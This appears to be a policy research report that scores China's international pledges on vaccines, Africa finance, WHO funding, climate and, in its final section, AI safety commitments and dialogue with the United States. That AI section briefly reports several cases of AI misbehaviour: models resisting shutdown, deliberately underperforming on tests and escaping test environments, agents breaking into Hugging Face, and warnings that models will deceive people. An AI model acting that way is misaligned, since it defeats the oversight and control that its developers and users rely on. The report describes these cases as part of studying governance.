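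In November 2021 Xi made a larger promise, telling African leaders that China would provide another billion doses to Africa, 600 million as gifts and 400 million through joint production with African countries. By August 2022 Chinese officials counted 189 million doses delivered to 27 African countries. They also reported joint production capacity of about 400 million doses a year, but that does not show how many doses were made. The whole continent received only a little over a billion doses from all suppliers, so China cannot have delivered anything close to its billion. This promise is rated "missed", although demand collapsed as the pandemic eased, and sending doses that many African governments no longer wanted would have helped nobody.

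### Finance for Africa

Xi promised the billion doses at the Forum on China–Africa Cooperation, a meeting held every three years at which China also announces funding. It offered $60 billion in 2015 and again in 2018, $40 billion in 2021 and 360 billion yuan (about $51 billion) in 2024.

These sums include more than aid. The 2024 figure consists of 210 billion yuan in credit lines, 80 billion in various kinds of assistance and 70 billion that Chinese companies are supposed to invest. A credit line is permission to borrow, so it can count as provided even if nobody draws on it. The 2021 figure included 10 billion dollars of China's reserve assets at the International Monetary Fund, to be passed on to African countries.

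China publishes no project-by-project account of the money, so much depends on what it counts as delivered. In 2018 Xi said that the 60 billion dollars promised in 2015 had been "either delivered or arranged". An arranged loan may be paid out over ten years or never. In August 2022 officials were more specific about one part of the 2021 package, saying that 3 billion of the 10 billion dollars in credit for African banks had been delivered.

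Researchers at Boston University track Chinese loans to African governments and state companies. By their count, lending peaked at over 28 billion dollars in 2016, fell to about 1 billion in 2022, recovered to 4.6 billion in 2023 and dropped again to about 2.1 billion in 2024. The total for 2022 to 2024, the three years covered by the 40 billion dollar pledge, was less than 8 billion. The count leaves out company investment and much trade finance, so it cannot show that China fell short by 32 billion. But it does show that the headline figures are a poor guide to how much African governments can borrow. Besides the halt to coal finance, several of those governments had debt problems, and Chinese banks had become more cautious.

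The pledges of 2015, 2018 and 2021 are best rated "met in part or on a narrow reading". The case for a higher rating is strongest for the 2015 pledge, because lending was high in 2016. The 2024 pledge runs to 2027, so it is "not yet testable".

### The World Health Organization

China made its most recent large health pledge in May 2025, four months after the United States announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization (WHO). Vice Premier Liu Guozhong promised the agency $500 million over five years, which would make China its largest state donor, according to Caixin's *$500 Million Pledge Makes China Top WHO Donor After U.S. Withdrawal* (2025). That is $100 million a year, compared with the roughly $640 million a year that the United States had been paying.

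Liu called the money "additional", and Trivium China's *Beijing pledges USD 500 million in additional funding for World Health Organization* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether it included the dues increase that members had just approved. China's mission in Geneva said that the sum covers the higher dues, "a certain amount" of voluntary money, and projects paid for through a Chinese development fund, according to Bernama's *China pledges US$500M to World Health Organisation over next 5 years* (2025).

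Part of the pledge is an increase in China's compulsory dues, which it would owe anyway. Members raised dues by 20 percent, and China's share of them rose from about 15 to 20 percent because its economy had grown. By a rough calculation, this raised China's yearly bill from a little under 90 million dollars to nearly 140 million. The increase comes to about 250 million over five years, or half of the pledge.

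The pledge runs until 2030 and is "not yet testable". The mission gave no yearly schedule and no figure for the voluntary part, so payments made so far cannot show whether China is on track. If China pays its dues on time, they will cover about half of the 500 million, but it already owes that money. The WHO reports voluntary contributions separately from dues, so they can be used to check whether China gives more than it owes.

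## What separates the pledges China keeps from those it does not?

China's pledge to fund the WHO is one of 12 that nobody can score yet. Another 28 have come due or apply continuously, which is enough for a rough test of what makes China keep a pledge.

The table lists all 40. Each row is one promise, except that three Africa funding packages share a row, as do two rounds of controls on fentanyl precursors. "Full" backing means the government issued the rule or supplied the money the promise called for, and "some" means it did so only in part. A "mixed" pledge limits emissions but lets the government meet the limit by building clean power. Three rows are domestic targets, two from five-year plans and one from the energy regulator.

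| Pledge | Year | Made by | Kind | Backing | Who could check | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon intensity 40–45% below 2005 by 2020 | 2009 | State Council | mixed | full: binding targets | official figures | met early |
| Non-fossil energy 15% by 2020 | 2009 | State Council | build-out | full: plans, price support | official figures | met early |
| Timber stock up 1.3bn m³ by 2020 | 2009 | State Council | build-out | full: planting schemes | official figures | met early |
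| 1,200 GW of wind and solar by 2030 | 2020 | Xi | build-out | full: fixed prices, state loans | official figures | met early |
| Timber stock up 6bn m³ by 2030 | 2020 | Xi | build-out | full: planting schemes | official figures | met early |
| Tariff cuts by 2010 | 2001 | treaty | restraint | full: new tariff rates | outsiders | met |
| Obey WTO rulings | 2001 | treaty | restraint | full: measures repealed | outsiders | met |
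| Close the ivory trade | 2015 | Xi | restraint | full: closure order | outsiders | met |
| Carbon intensity down 18%, 2016–20 | 2016 | five-year plan | mixed | full: provincial quotas | official figures | met |
| Control all fentanyl-type drugs | 2018 | Xi | restraint | full: class-wide ban | outsiders | met |
| Pursue ratification of forced-labour conventions | 2020 | draft EU deal | restraint | full: legislature's approval | outsiders | met |
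| End CFC production by 2010 | 1991 | treaty | restraint | full: ban, foreign grants | outsiders | in part |
| Wider WTO terms | 2001 | treaty | restraint | some | outsiders, partly | in part |
| Africa funding, $40–60bn each time | 2015, 2018, 2021 | Xi | build-out | some: credit lines | outsiders, partly | in part |
| Phase One legal reforms | 2020 | US deal | restraint | full: laws revised | outsiders, partly | in part |
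| Strictly limit growth in coal use to 2025 | 2021 | Xi | restraint | none | official figures | in part |
| No new coal plants abroad | 2021 | Xi | restraint | some: state lending ended | outsiders | in part |
| 2bn vaccine doses in 2021 | 2021 | Xi | build-out | some: mostly sales | outsiders | in part |
| Destroy HFC-23 | 2021 | treaty | restraint | some | outsiders | in part |
| Retire 30 GW of coal plants by 2025 | 2022 | energy regulator | restraint | some | outsiders | in part |
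| Control fentanyl precursors | 2024, 2025 | officials, US deal | restraint | full: chemicals listed | outsiders, partly | in part |
| Hong Kong's political freedoms to 2047 | 1984 | treaty | restraint | none | outsiders | missed |
| Join procurement agreement "as soon as possible" | 2001 | treaty | restraint | some: seven offers | outsiders | missed |
| No hacking for commercial gain | 2015 | Xi | restraint | none known | outsiders, partly | missed after about a year |
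| Extra $200bn of US exports, 2020–21 | 2020 | US deal | build-out | some: state buyers | outsiders | missed |
| Strictly control new coal power | 2021 | Xi | restraint | none | outsiders | missed |
| Carbon intensity down 18%, 2021–25 | 2021 | five-year plan | mixed | full: provincial quotas | official figures | missed |
| 1bn vaccine doses for Africa | 2021 | Xi | build-out | some | outsiders | missed |
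| Hong Kong's economic system to 2047 | 1984 | treaty | restraint | full: local laws | outsiders | not yet testable |
| Ratify the civil and political covenant | 1998 | signed treaty | restraint | none | outsiders | not yet testable |
| Carbon peak before 2030 | 2020 | Xi | mixed | full: provincial grading | official figures | not yet testable |
| Carbon neutrality before 2060 | 2020 | Xi | mixed | some: no cap yet | official figures | not yet testable |
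| Non-fossil energy 25% by 2030 | 2020 | Xi | build-out | full: binding target | official figures | not yet testable |
| Carbon intensity over 65% below 2005 by 2030 | 2021 | UN climate plan | mixed | full: binding target | official figures | not yet testable |
| Phase down coal use, 2026–30 | 2021 | Xi | restraint | some | official figures | not yet testable |
| Africa funding, 360bn yuan by 2027 | 2024 | Xi | build-out | some: credit lines | outsiders, partly | not yet testable |
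| Greenhouse gases 7–10% below peak by 2035 | 2025 | Xi | mixed | some | official figures | not yet testable |
| 3,600 GW of wind and solar by 2035 | 2025 | Xi | build-out | full: plans, auctions | official figures | not yet testable |
| US soybeans, 25m tonnes a year to 2028 | 2025 | US deal | build-out | some: state buyers | outsiders | not yet testable |
| $500m for the WHO by 2030 | 2025 | vice premier | build-out | some | outsiders | not yet testable |

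### How often China kept its word

China fully met 11 of the 28 pledges that are due (39 percent), partly met 10 and missed 7. The share fully met depends heavily on what one counts.

| Way of counting | Kept | Due | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partly met pledges count as kept | 21 | 28 | 75% |
| Partly met pledges count as failures | 11 | 28 | 39% |
| The same, without three pledges that needed little effort | 8 | 25 | 32% |
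| The same, restraint pledges only | 5 | 17 | 29% |
| The same, build-out pledges only | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The three pledges that needed little effort are the 1,200 GW wind and solar target and the two forest goals. The ivory ban arguably belongs with them, since it was easy to keep. Excluding the ban, China fully met four of 16 restraint pledges, or 25 percent.

China seems to keep build-out pledges more often than restraint pledges, but the evidence is thin. Two of the four build-out successes concern trees, and without them the rate is two out of six, about the same as for restraint. The gap also disappears if partly met pledges count as kept, since China then kept 13 of 17 restraint pledges (76 percent) and six of eight build-out pledges (75 percent). Restraint pledges differ in that almost half of them were only partly met. The gap will probably widen as more pledges fall due, because China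 is likely to meet its targets of 3,600 GW and a 25 percent non-fossil share early.

With so few cases, chance alone could produce differences of this size. If the 17 restraint pledges were a random sample, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 13 to 53 percent. For the build-out pledges, the range would be about 22 to 78 percent.

The 28 pledges are not a random sample either. Pledges get onto a list like this because they were prominent and somebody measured the result. China fully met six of the 12 climate pledges and five of the 16 others, so a list with fewer climate pledges would show a lower share met. The cases are also not independent, because one boom in clean power helped with several climate pledges. Some verdicts are close calls. The hacking promise counts as missed, although China may have kept it for a year, and the soybean promise counts as not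 yet due, although China has reportedly made the first round of purchases. Leaving out the three domestic targets barely changes the share met, which becomes ten of 25, or 40 percent.

### Testing the explanations

Several of the usual explanations for why China keeps some promises and breaks others can be set against the 28 cases.

| Pledges that are due | Met | In part | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
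| Xi announced it | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| It came from a treaty, a deal, a plan or other officials | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Full backing | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Some or no backing | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Outsiders could check the result | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Outsiders could check it partly | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Mainly official figures | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Restraint, central government could largely comply by its own order | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Restraint, many firms, provinces or agencies had to comply | 0 | 7 | 3 |

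The speaker's rank predicts almost nothing about whether China keeps a pledge. China fully met four of the 11 pledges Xi announced and seven of the other 17. Legal form is no better a predictor, since China fully met only two of the seven obligations it took on by treaty.

Backing looks like a very strong predictor of whether China keeps a pledge, but part of the link is true by definition. China promised to control fentanyl-type drugs as a class, so the rule that backed the promise also fulfilled it. The same is true of the ivory order. Governments are also more willing to spend money and issue rules for things they already want, so backing may be a sign of intent and have little effect of its own. And anyone who rates the backing afterwards already knows whether the pledge was kept. A fairer test would rate it when the pledge is made, and many of these pledges, including the one to peak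 emissions, would then have been rated as having no backing. The only clear failure with full backing is the 18 percent cut in carbon intensity for 2021–2025.

China fully met six of the eight pledges that outsiders judge mainly from Chinese figures, but only five of the 15 that they can check for themselves. Outside measurement is unlikely to have caused the failures. The first group consists mostly of energy and forest targets that suited the government anyway, and official figures may also overstate China's results. Individual cases are a better guide to the effect of measurement, and they are mixed. Foreign measurements prompted a crackdown on CFC-11 but have not settled the dispute over HFC-23, and plant-by-plant tracking of coal projects did not stop the permits of 2022 and 2023.

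The number of actors a pledge depends on explains more. All five restraint pledges that China fully met required only steps that the central government could take itself, such as cutting a tariff or approving a convention. None required it to guarantee how thousands of companies or officials would behave afterwards. In two cases, that behaviour fell short of what foreigners had hoped for. Chemical sellers moved from fentanyl to its precursors, and the evidence from Xinjiang suggests that China is breaching the forced-labour conventions it ratified. The pledge on coal plants abroad also fits, since China kept the part that a few state banks could carry out but not the part that depended on private smelters.

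Control does not help if the leadership itself wants to break the promise. Beijing needed nobody's cooperation to leave Hong Kong's political freedoms alone.

That points to the explanation analysts mention most, which is whether a pledge fits China's industrial and security goals. Six of the seven missed pledges clashed with at least one of these goals, if growth and the control of dissent are included. Coal plants protected provinces from blackouts, commercial hacking brought in technology, and buying more American food and energy would have deepened China's dependence on a rival. The missed pledge of doses for Africa is the exception. Among the pledges China met, the clearest case of giving up something it valued was dropping its duties on rare-earth exports to comply with WTO rulings. Ten years later, it restricted those exports again on security grounds.

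Governments have so many goals that one of them will fit almost any outcome, which weakens this explanation. If China had approved few coal plants after 2021, people would have pointed to its interest in clean air. The explanation is most reliable where the goal was on record before the promise, as it was for wind and solar.

One can judge in advance how easy a target is by comparing it with the existing trend. The 1,200 GW goal was close to what China would have reached at its 2015–2020 building rate, and China met it years early. The Phase One purchase targets were far above the trend, and China fell well short. But the trend can be misleading, as it was for the 2021–2025 carbon-intensity target, which China did not beat although analysts had expected it to.

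### Shallow promises, honest failures and costly signals

Scholars of international law argued over a similar puzzle in the 1990s. Governments seemed to obey most treaties even though hardly anyone punished violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that finding but doubted that it was good news. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less may choose easier music.

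Governments also choose which agreements to make. Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it requires a state to act very differently from how it would have acted anyway, which is close to what additionality measures. High compliance with shallow agreements is weak evidence of how a state would treat a deep one.

In a model of two governments that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty as the agreed cut gets larger, so a deeper treaty needs a harsher punishment for cheating. In the model, two periods of retaliation are enough to support a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of endless retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 percent.

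Nobody can enforce a declaratory pledge, so on this theory China should keep mostly the shallow ones. The five pledges that it met early fit reasonably well, although more than doubling the non-fossil share in 15 years was not shallow. The WTO terms also fit, since they were deep and backed by a tribunal whose rulings China obeyed. The Phase One purchases fit less well. China fell far short even though the United States had just shown that it would use tariffs, perhaps because no punishment could have produced the tourists or the demand that the deal assumed.

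Chayes and Chayes (1993), among the scholars Downs and his co-authors were answering, argue in *On Compliance* that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed for. A government that negotiates carefully and then builds routines around the agreement will usually comply without recalculating its interests each time.

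CFC-11 is the best example of China failing to keep a pledge for lack of capacity, since it had banned the gas but could barely monitor it. The pandemic partly excuses China's shortfall under the Phase One trade deal, and collapsing demand partly excuses its failure to deliver all the vaccine doses it promised Africa. Lack of capacity does not explain the national security law in Hong Kong, which was a deliberate act, or the hacking, if state agencies ordered it, as American prosecutors say.

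Vague wording is harder to excuse in a speech than in a treaty. Treaties are often vague because many governments have to agree on the text. Xi did not need any other government's agreement when he promised to "strictly control" new coal plants, so the vague wording was China's own choice.

Chayes and Chayes also argue that nobody can measure a state's overall compliance. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The same objection applies to the 39 percent figure, which covers only prominent pledges and leaves out the many routine agreements that China keeps without anyone noticing.

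A country can keep a pledge that is too weak to achieve its purpose. Members of the international whaling convention fully respected its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. China could likewise fully meet its 2035 emissions target and still be far from a 1.5°C path.

If the wording of a pledge reveals little, it may help to look at what leaders spent or put at risk by making it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a commitment believable. They can tie their hands, so that they suffer later if they break their word, for instance because voters punish them. Or they can sink costs by spending money immediately, for instance on moving troops.

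Few people inside China can punish Xi for breaking a promise to foreigners, since he faces neither a contested election nor a legal opposition. Pledges constrain him mainly when another government can penalize China for breaking them, as with its WTO commitments and the fentanyl ban he promised as part of a tariff truce. The new carbon grades for provinces constrain provincial leaders, but the central government can relax them whenever it wants.

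China has spent heavily on desert wind farms and long-distance power lines. This spending is good evidence that it wants clean power, but weaker evidence that it will close coal plants, on which it has also spent heavily.

### Rating targets before they fall due

In *Global implications of uncertainty in China's climate policy delivery*, Zhang, Pye and colleagues (2026) tried to judge, before the deadlines, how believable China's climate targets are. They collected 292 numerical targets from 58 documents the central government issued between 2020 and 2025, and scored the 47 they could measure and feed into a model of the world's energy system. These 47 cover sectors that produce about 96 percent of China's carbon dioxide.

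Each target's score depends on the rank of the body that issued it (30 percent), whether it is in the 2021–2025 five-year plan (20 percent) and progress (50 percent). Progress is the percentage of the target completed divided by the percentage of the time elapsed. A ten-year target that is 60 percent complete after five years scores 120 percent, so it is ahead of schedule. Targets that China has already reached form a separate category. The top third of the rest count as highly credible, the middle third as medium and the bottom third as low.

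Most targets for renewable power and electric vehicles were rated achieved or highly credible. So were most targets for domestic oil and gas production, pipelines and storage. Industrial targets did badly, notably those for energy intensity and the use of scrap steel. The rules for industrial efficiency cover only firms above a certain size, and even among those the government rarely requires more than half to reach the advanced standard. The main problem with coal is the lack of explicit limits. Zhang and colleagues say the phrases "strictly limit" and "strictly control" leave local officials free to interpret them, and officials did so after Xi's promise of April 2021.

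The method has some weaknesses as a guide to whether China will keep its word. The three classes are relative, so a third of the unfinished targets will always count as highly credible, however poor they all are. The progress figures come mostly from official announcements. For the 18 percent cut in carbon intensity, the formula would give progress of about 69 percent using the yearly figures and 98 percent using the total that the government published in March 2026. Half of the score rewards being ahead of schedule, which easy targets usually are, and Zhang and colleagues describe five-year-plan targets as typically cautious and realistic. They did test five alternative weightings, and only two targets changed class.

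Some researchers treat targets from higher authorities as more credible because these attract more money and monitoring. The 28 pledges don't directly support this, since Xi's own did no better than the rest. Both findings could hold if an authority's rank matters only when money and monitoring actually follow.

The second half of the study translates credibility into emissions by comparing four scenarios for China. In the most pessimistic, called Great Wall, the economy stagnates and China sticks only to targets it has already achieved. In Red Sun, the economy booms and climate goals come second. China reaches neutrality by 2060 in Calm Sea and by 2050 in Green Lights. The study models each scenario twice, first assuming that other countries do only what their current climate plans require, then assuming that they also pursue their net-zero pledges.

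| Outcome across the four futures for China | Others follow current plans | Others also pursue net zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World CO2 emissions to 2050 (billion tonnes) | 1,031–1,106 | 1,006–1,081 |
| World CO2 emissions to 2100 (billion tonnes) | 1,909–2,421 | 1,153–1,634 |
| Warming by 2100 | 2.46–2.63°C | 2.05–2.23°C |

By 2100, China's cumulative emissions in the best and worst of the study's four scenarios differ by about 500 billion tonnes, or some 40 years of emissions at the current rate, and the resulting warming differs by about 0.17°C. The study's summary attributes this gap to "policy delivery uncertainty alone", which overstates the role of policy delivery because the scenarios also differ in economic growth, population and the cost of technology.

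About 75 billion tonnes of the gap arise by 2050, so roughly 85 percent comes after that. Meeting the 7 to 10 percent target for 2035 would save just 4 to 10 billion tonnes. Closing the gap therefore depends almost entirely on whether China reaches neutrality and stays there, and progress on targets that end in 2025 or 2030 is weak evidence that it will.

### China beside other governments

Whether a success rate of 39 percent is poor depends on how other governments do. The only long series that scores many countries on one scale comes from the University of Toronto, where the G20 Research Group grades members of the G20, a club of large economies, on promises made at their yearly summits. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised. The group converts the average into a percentage, so a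 country with all zeros gets 50 percent.

*2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur 2025) gives China a compliance score of 77 percent, tied for ninth out of 21 with France and Germany. The average was 70 percent. Brazil and the European Union led with 92 percent, and the United States came last with 27. *2022 G20 Bali Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra, Khan and Ignatov 2023) also puts China joint ninth, with 83 percent against an average of 79. China started badly, with 30 percent after the 2009 London summit, but each of its final scores since 2014 has been between 76 and 88 percent.

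On this measure China does slightly better than the average member. The percentages overstate every member's compliance, though, because a score of 0 earns half credit. China's 77 percent comes from full compliance with eight of 13 promises, or 62 percent of them, plus four scores of 0 and a −1 on equality for women at work. Scoring the 28 Chinese pledges on the Toronto scale gives 57 percent, 20 points below the Rio result.

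Much of that difference probably comes from the promises themselves. The group selects a small sample, 13 of the 174 commitments made in Rio and 15 of the 223 made in Bali, and prefers those that members can act on within a year. Hazra and colleagues explain that for promises that run over several years, a full mark may require only clear, visible progress and public statements of support. China got full marks for the Rio promise on greenhouse gases, which began "We recognize the need" for deep cuts, although its emissions barely moved during the period assessed.

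The promises are often shallow in the sense Downs and his co-authors meant. According to the G20 Research Group, most of the 195 commitments from the 2025 Johannesburg summit were weak and largely committed members to what they were already doing.

Scores also depend on which promises the researchers pick. *Comparison of G20 Compliance Scores, 2008–2012* (Bracht, 2013) gives the Seoul summit an average of 75 percent on 13 commitments and 69 percent on 35, mainly because the longer list included more development commitments. A gap of a few points between two countries' scores therefore means little.

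The American score fell from 80 percent after Bali to 27 percent after Rio, a drop too large to be an effect of sampling. Donald Trump was president for most of the Rio period, and a change of government can undo American promises within months. That risk is smaller for China, which has had the same leader since 2012, but its promises depend more on what he and the people around him consider urgent, as the blackouts of 2021 showed.

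## What has China promised on AI safety, and what has it put behind the words?

Chinese leaders have described the risks of AI in increasingly urgent terms since 2023, but most of their statements express concern or call on all governments to act. Few say what China itself will do, and China can break its word only on those. The only ones that include a number concern training courses and weather warnings.

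### Concerns, calls and promises

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of the strongest quotations as evidence that Beijing is willing to coordinate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian group behind the paper, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so it had reason to pick the most hopeful lines.

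Some of China's statements on AI safety only express concern. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would bring a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. In September 2026 TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee saw a "self-accelerating trend" towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It wrote that whether this might outrun human control "demands attention and vigilance". The framework also covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly in tests or broke out of their test environments. These are specific worries for an official body, but the framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking any rule.

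China's main diplomatic texts are mostly calls for joint action. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the foreign ministry supported talks at the UN "to establish an international institution to govern AI". Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, agreeing with the United States and other countries that AI developers and users should act "in a manner that is safe". In its Action Plan of July 2025, the ministry called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Premier Li Qiang wanted countries to agree on a global framework "as soon as possible", the same phrase China used in 2001 about joining the procurement agreement.

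Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 is the most authoritative of these texts. He said that "we must" constantly refine measures to "forestall loss of control", where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. He also called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". "We" seems to mean all countries, so the passage places no special obligation on China, and it sets no deadline.

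| Statement | Date | Type | Number, deadline or checkable act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN ambassador Zhang Jun: people must be able to "press the stop button" | July 2023 | call | none |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | call | none |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | call | none |
| Xi and Biden: people keep control of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | own conduct | an act that outsiders cannot check |
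| Ding Xuexiang on the "gray rhino" | January 2025 | concern | none |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | call | none |
| "AI Plus" guidelines: monitoring, early warning, emergency response | August 2025 | own conduct | checkable act, no date |
| Xi on loss of control | July 2026 | concern and call | none |
| AI training for developing countries | July 2026 | own conduct | 5,000 places in five years |
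| "Mazu" weather warnings | July 2026 | own conduct | 30 countries in five years |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | concern | none |
| Incident channel with the United States | September 2026 | own conduct, shared | checkable act, no date |
| AI dialogue with the United States | September 2026 | own conduct, shared | first meeting by November 2026, according to Washington |
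| People take part in military decisions | November 2026 | own conduct, on the American account | an act that outsiders cannot check |

Seven of the 14 statements concern China's own conduct. The two that include numbers come from a commentary on Xi's speech, published on the website of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. Both are build-out pledges that China could meet without making any advanced AI model safer. The two promises about weapons would restrain China's own armed forces, but foreigners cannot inspect how Chinese commanders use AI.

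### Has the dialogue with Washington met?

China's joint promises with the United States are easier to test, because another government can report whether anything happened. Chinese and American officials held one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not hold a second before President Biden left office.

Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, Xi and Trump met at the White House and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI and set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

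The two governments described the dialogue differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But on 28 September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said the UN should have the central role in governing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Guo offered no agenda, while Bessent, the US treasury secretary, suggested one that included uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state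 groups.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that before China and the United States could run an incident channel, each government would have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. That had just happened in the United States, where in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

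China already has part of such a system. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. This rule would cover an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, but probably not a model that tries to escape from a laboratory test and fails.

On 10 November Bessent said that Xi and Trump's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

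The presidents met on 19 November, and the accounts again differ. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), on the web forum LessWrong. Bessent said that both sides had agreed to launch no major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's short published record of the meeting has little detail, so the evidence for the military promise is largely Bessent's word. By the Chinese account, the two sides also pledged more cooperation on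 AI, but neither announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported.

There is no public sign that the dialogue has held its first session. The September trade talks touched on AI before the dialogue existed, and the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither was the meeting the White House had announced. In December, India's Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

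Unless officials met in secret, the two governments missed the November date. Nobody has said which side caused the delay, so the missed date is weak evidence about China in particular. The incident channel has no deadline, so it is "not yet testable".

### What the companies signed

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up safety teams, test models before releasing or updating them, protect data, secure their infrastructure, disclose more about their models, and do safety research.

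The text has no numbers or deadlines, and a company could keep most of its promises with little effort. The most concrete promise is on testing. For large models, the signatories give priority to testing understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as health care, finance and law. They do not mention testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The text mentions "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents only as a subject for research. On transparency, the companies promise to disclose their governance measures and to tell the public what a model can do and what its risks are, but they could do this without publishing any test results.

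In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compares the Chinese companies' commitments with those that Western companies and Zhipu made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some of the wording is identical, and he thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. But the Seoul signatories also promised to set red lines, meaning levels of dangerous capability at which they would take pre-planned steps. The Chinese companies promised only to define "realistic safety risk baselines". Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show it was embracing AI.

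He also gives a good reason not to dismiss the commitments, because voluntary pledges in China can be a trial run for regulation. The alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry, and its earlier voluntary recommendations, from 2019 and 2020, became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

The evidence on whether the signatories publish their safety tests is patchy and comes mostly from 2025. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation to its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published that September. Zhipu has a weaker record. It promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, an American research group, compared the frameworks of 12 companies in 2025, and Zhipu was not among them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F in its safety index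 that summer.

Outside groups have tested Chinese models. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a Global Times feature, cites an evaluation in which a data company and a Shanghai university put 313 high-risk science and technology questions to 38 Chinese and foreign models. Such tests are useful, but they cannot replace a developer's own tests before release, because outsiders can test only the models they can use.

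The list of signatories also has gaps. The first 17 did not include Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, which Chen and Gu praise as the world's largest open-source model by number of parameters (the values a model learns in training).

### A safety institute that does not test models

In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of the Paris summit, as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is a study of the association based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

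CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. Its main job is to represent China in international talks and to advise the government. It does not itself test companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as skill in cyberattacks, as the British and American institutes do, and it showed few signs of taking on such work at home.

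CnAISDA's strength is its people, who include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science); and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Several have spoken openly about catastrophic risks, and Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Singer and colleagues think the association gives such experts a better platform, and that the experts' influence on policy may matter more than the association itself. They also think the government backs it mainly to gain a place in the global discussion.

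Some members do test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an analysis of risks such as cyberattacks, self-replication and deception in Chinese and foreign models, and concluded that none had crossed its red lines. Singer and colleagues caution that it is sometimes unclear what the members' tests involve and how good they are.

CnAISDA scores low on the signs of effort used to judge the climate pledges. It has no known budget of its own and no power to make a company hand over a model or to block a release. By contrast, the British government gave the body that became its AI safety institute an initial 100 million pounds.

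### The rules that do bind

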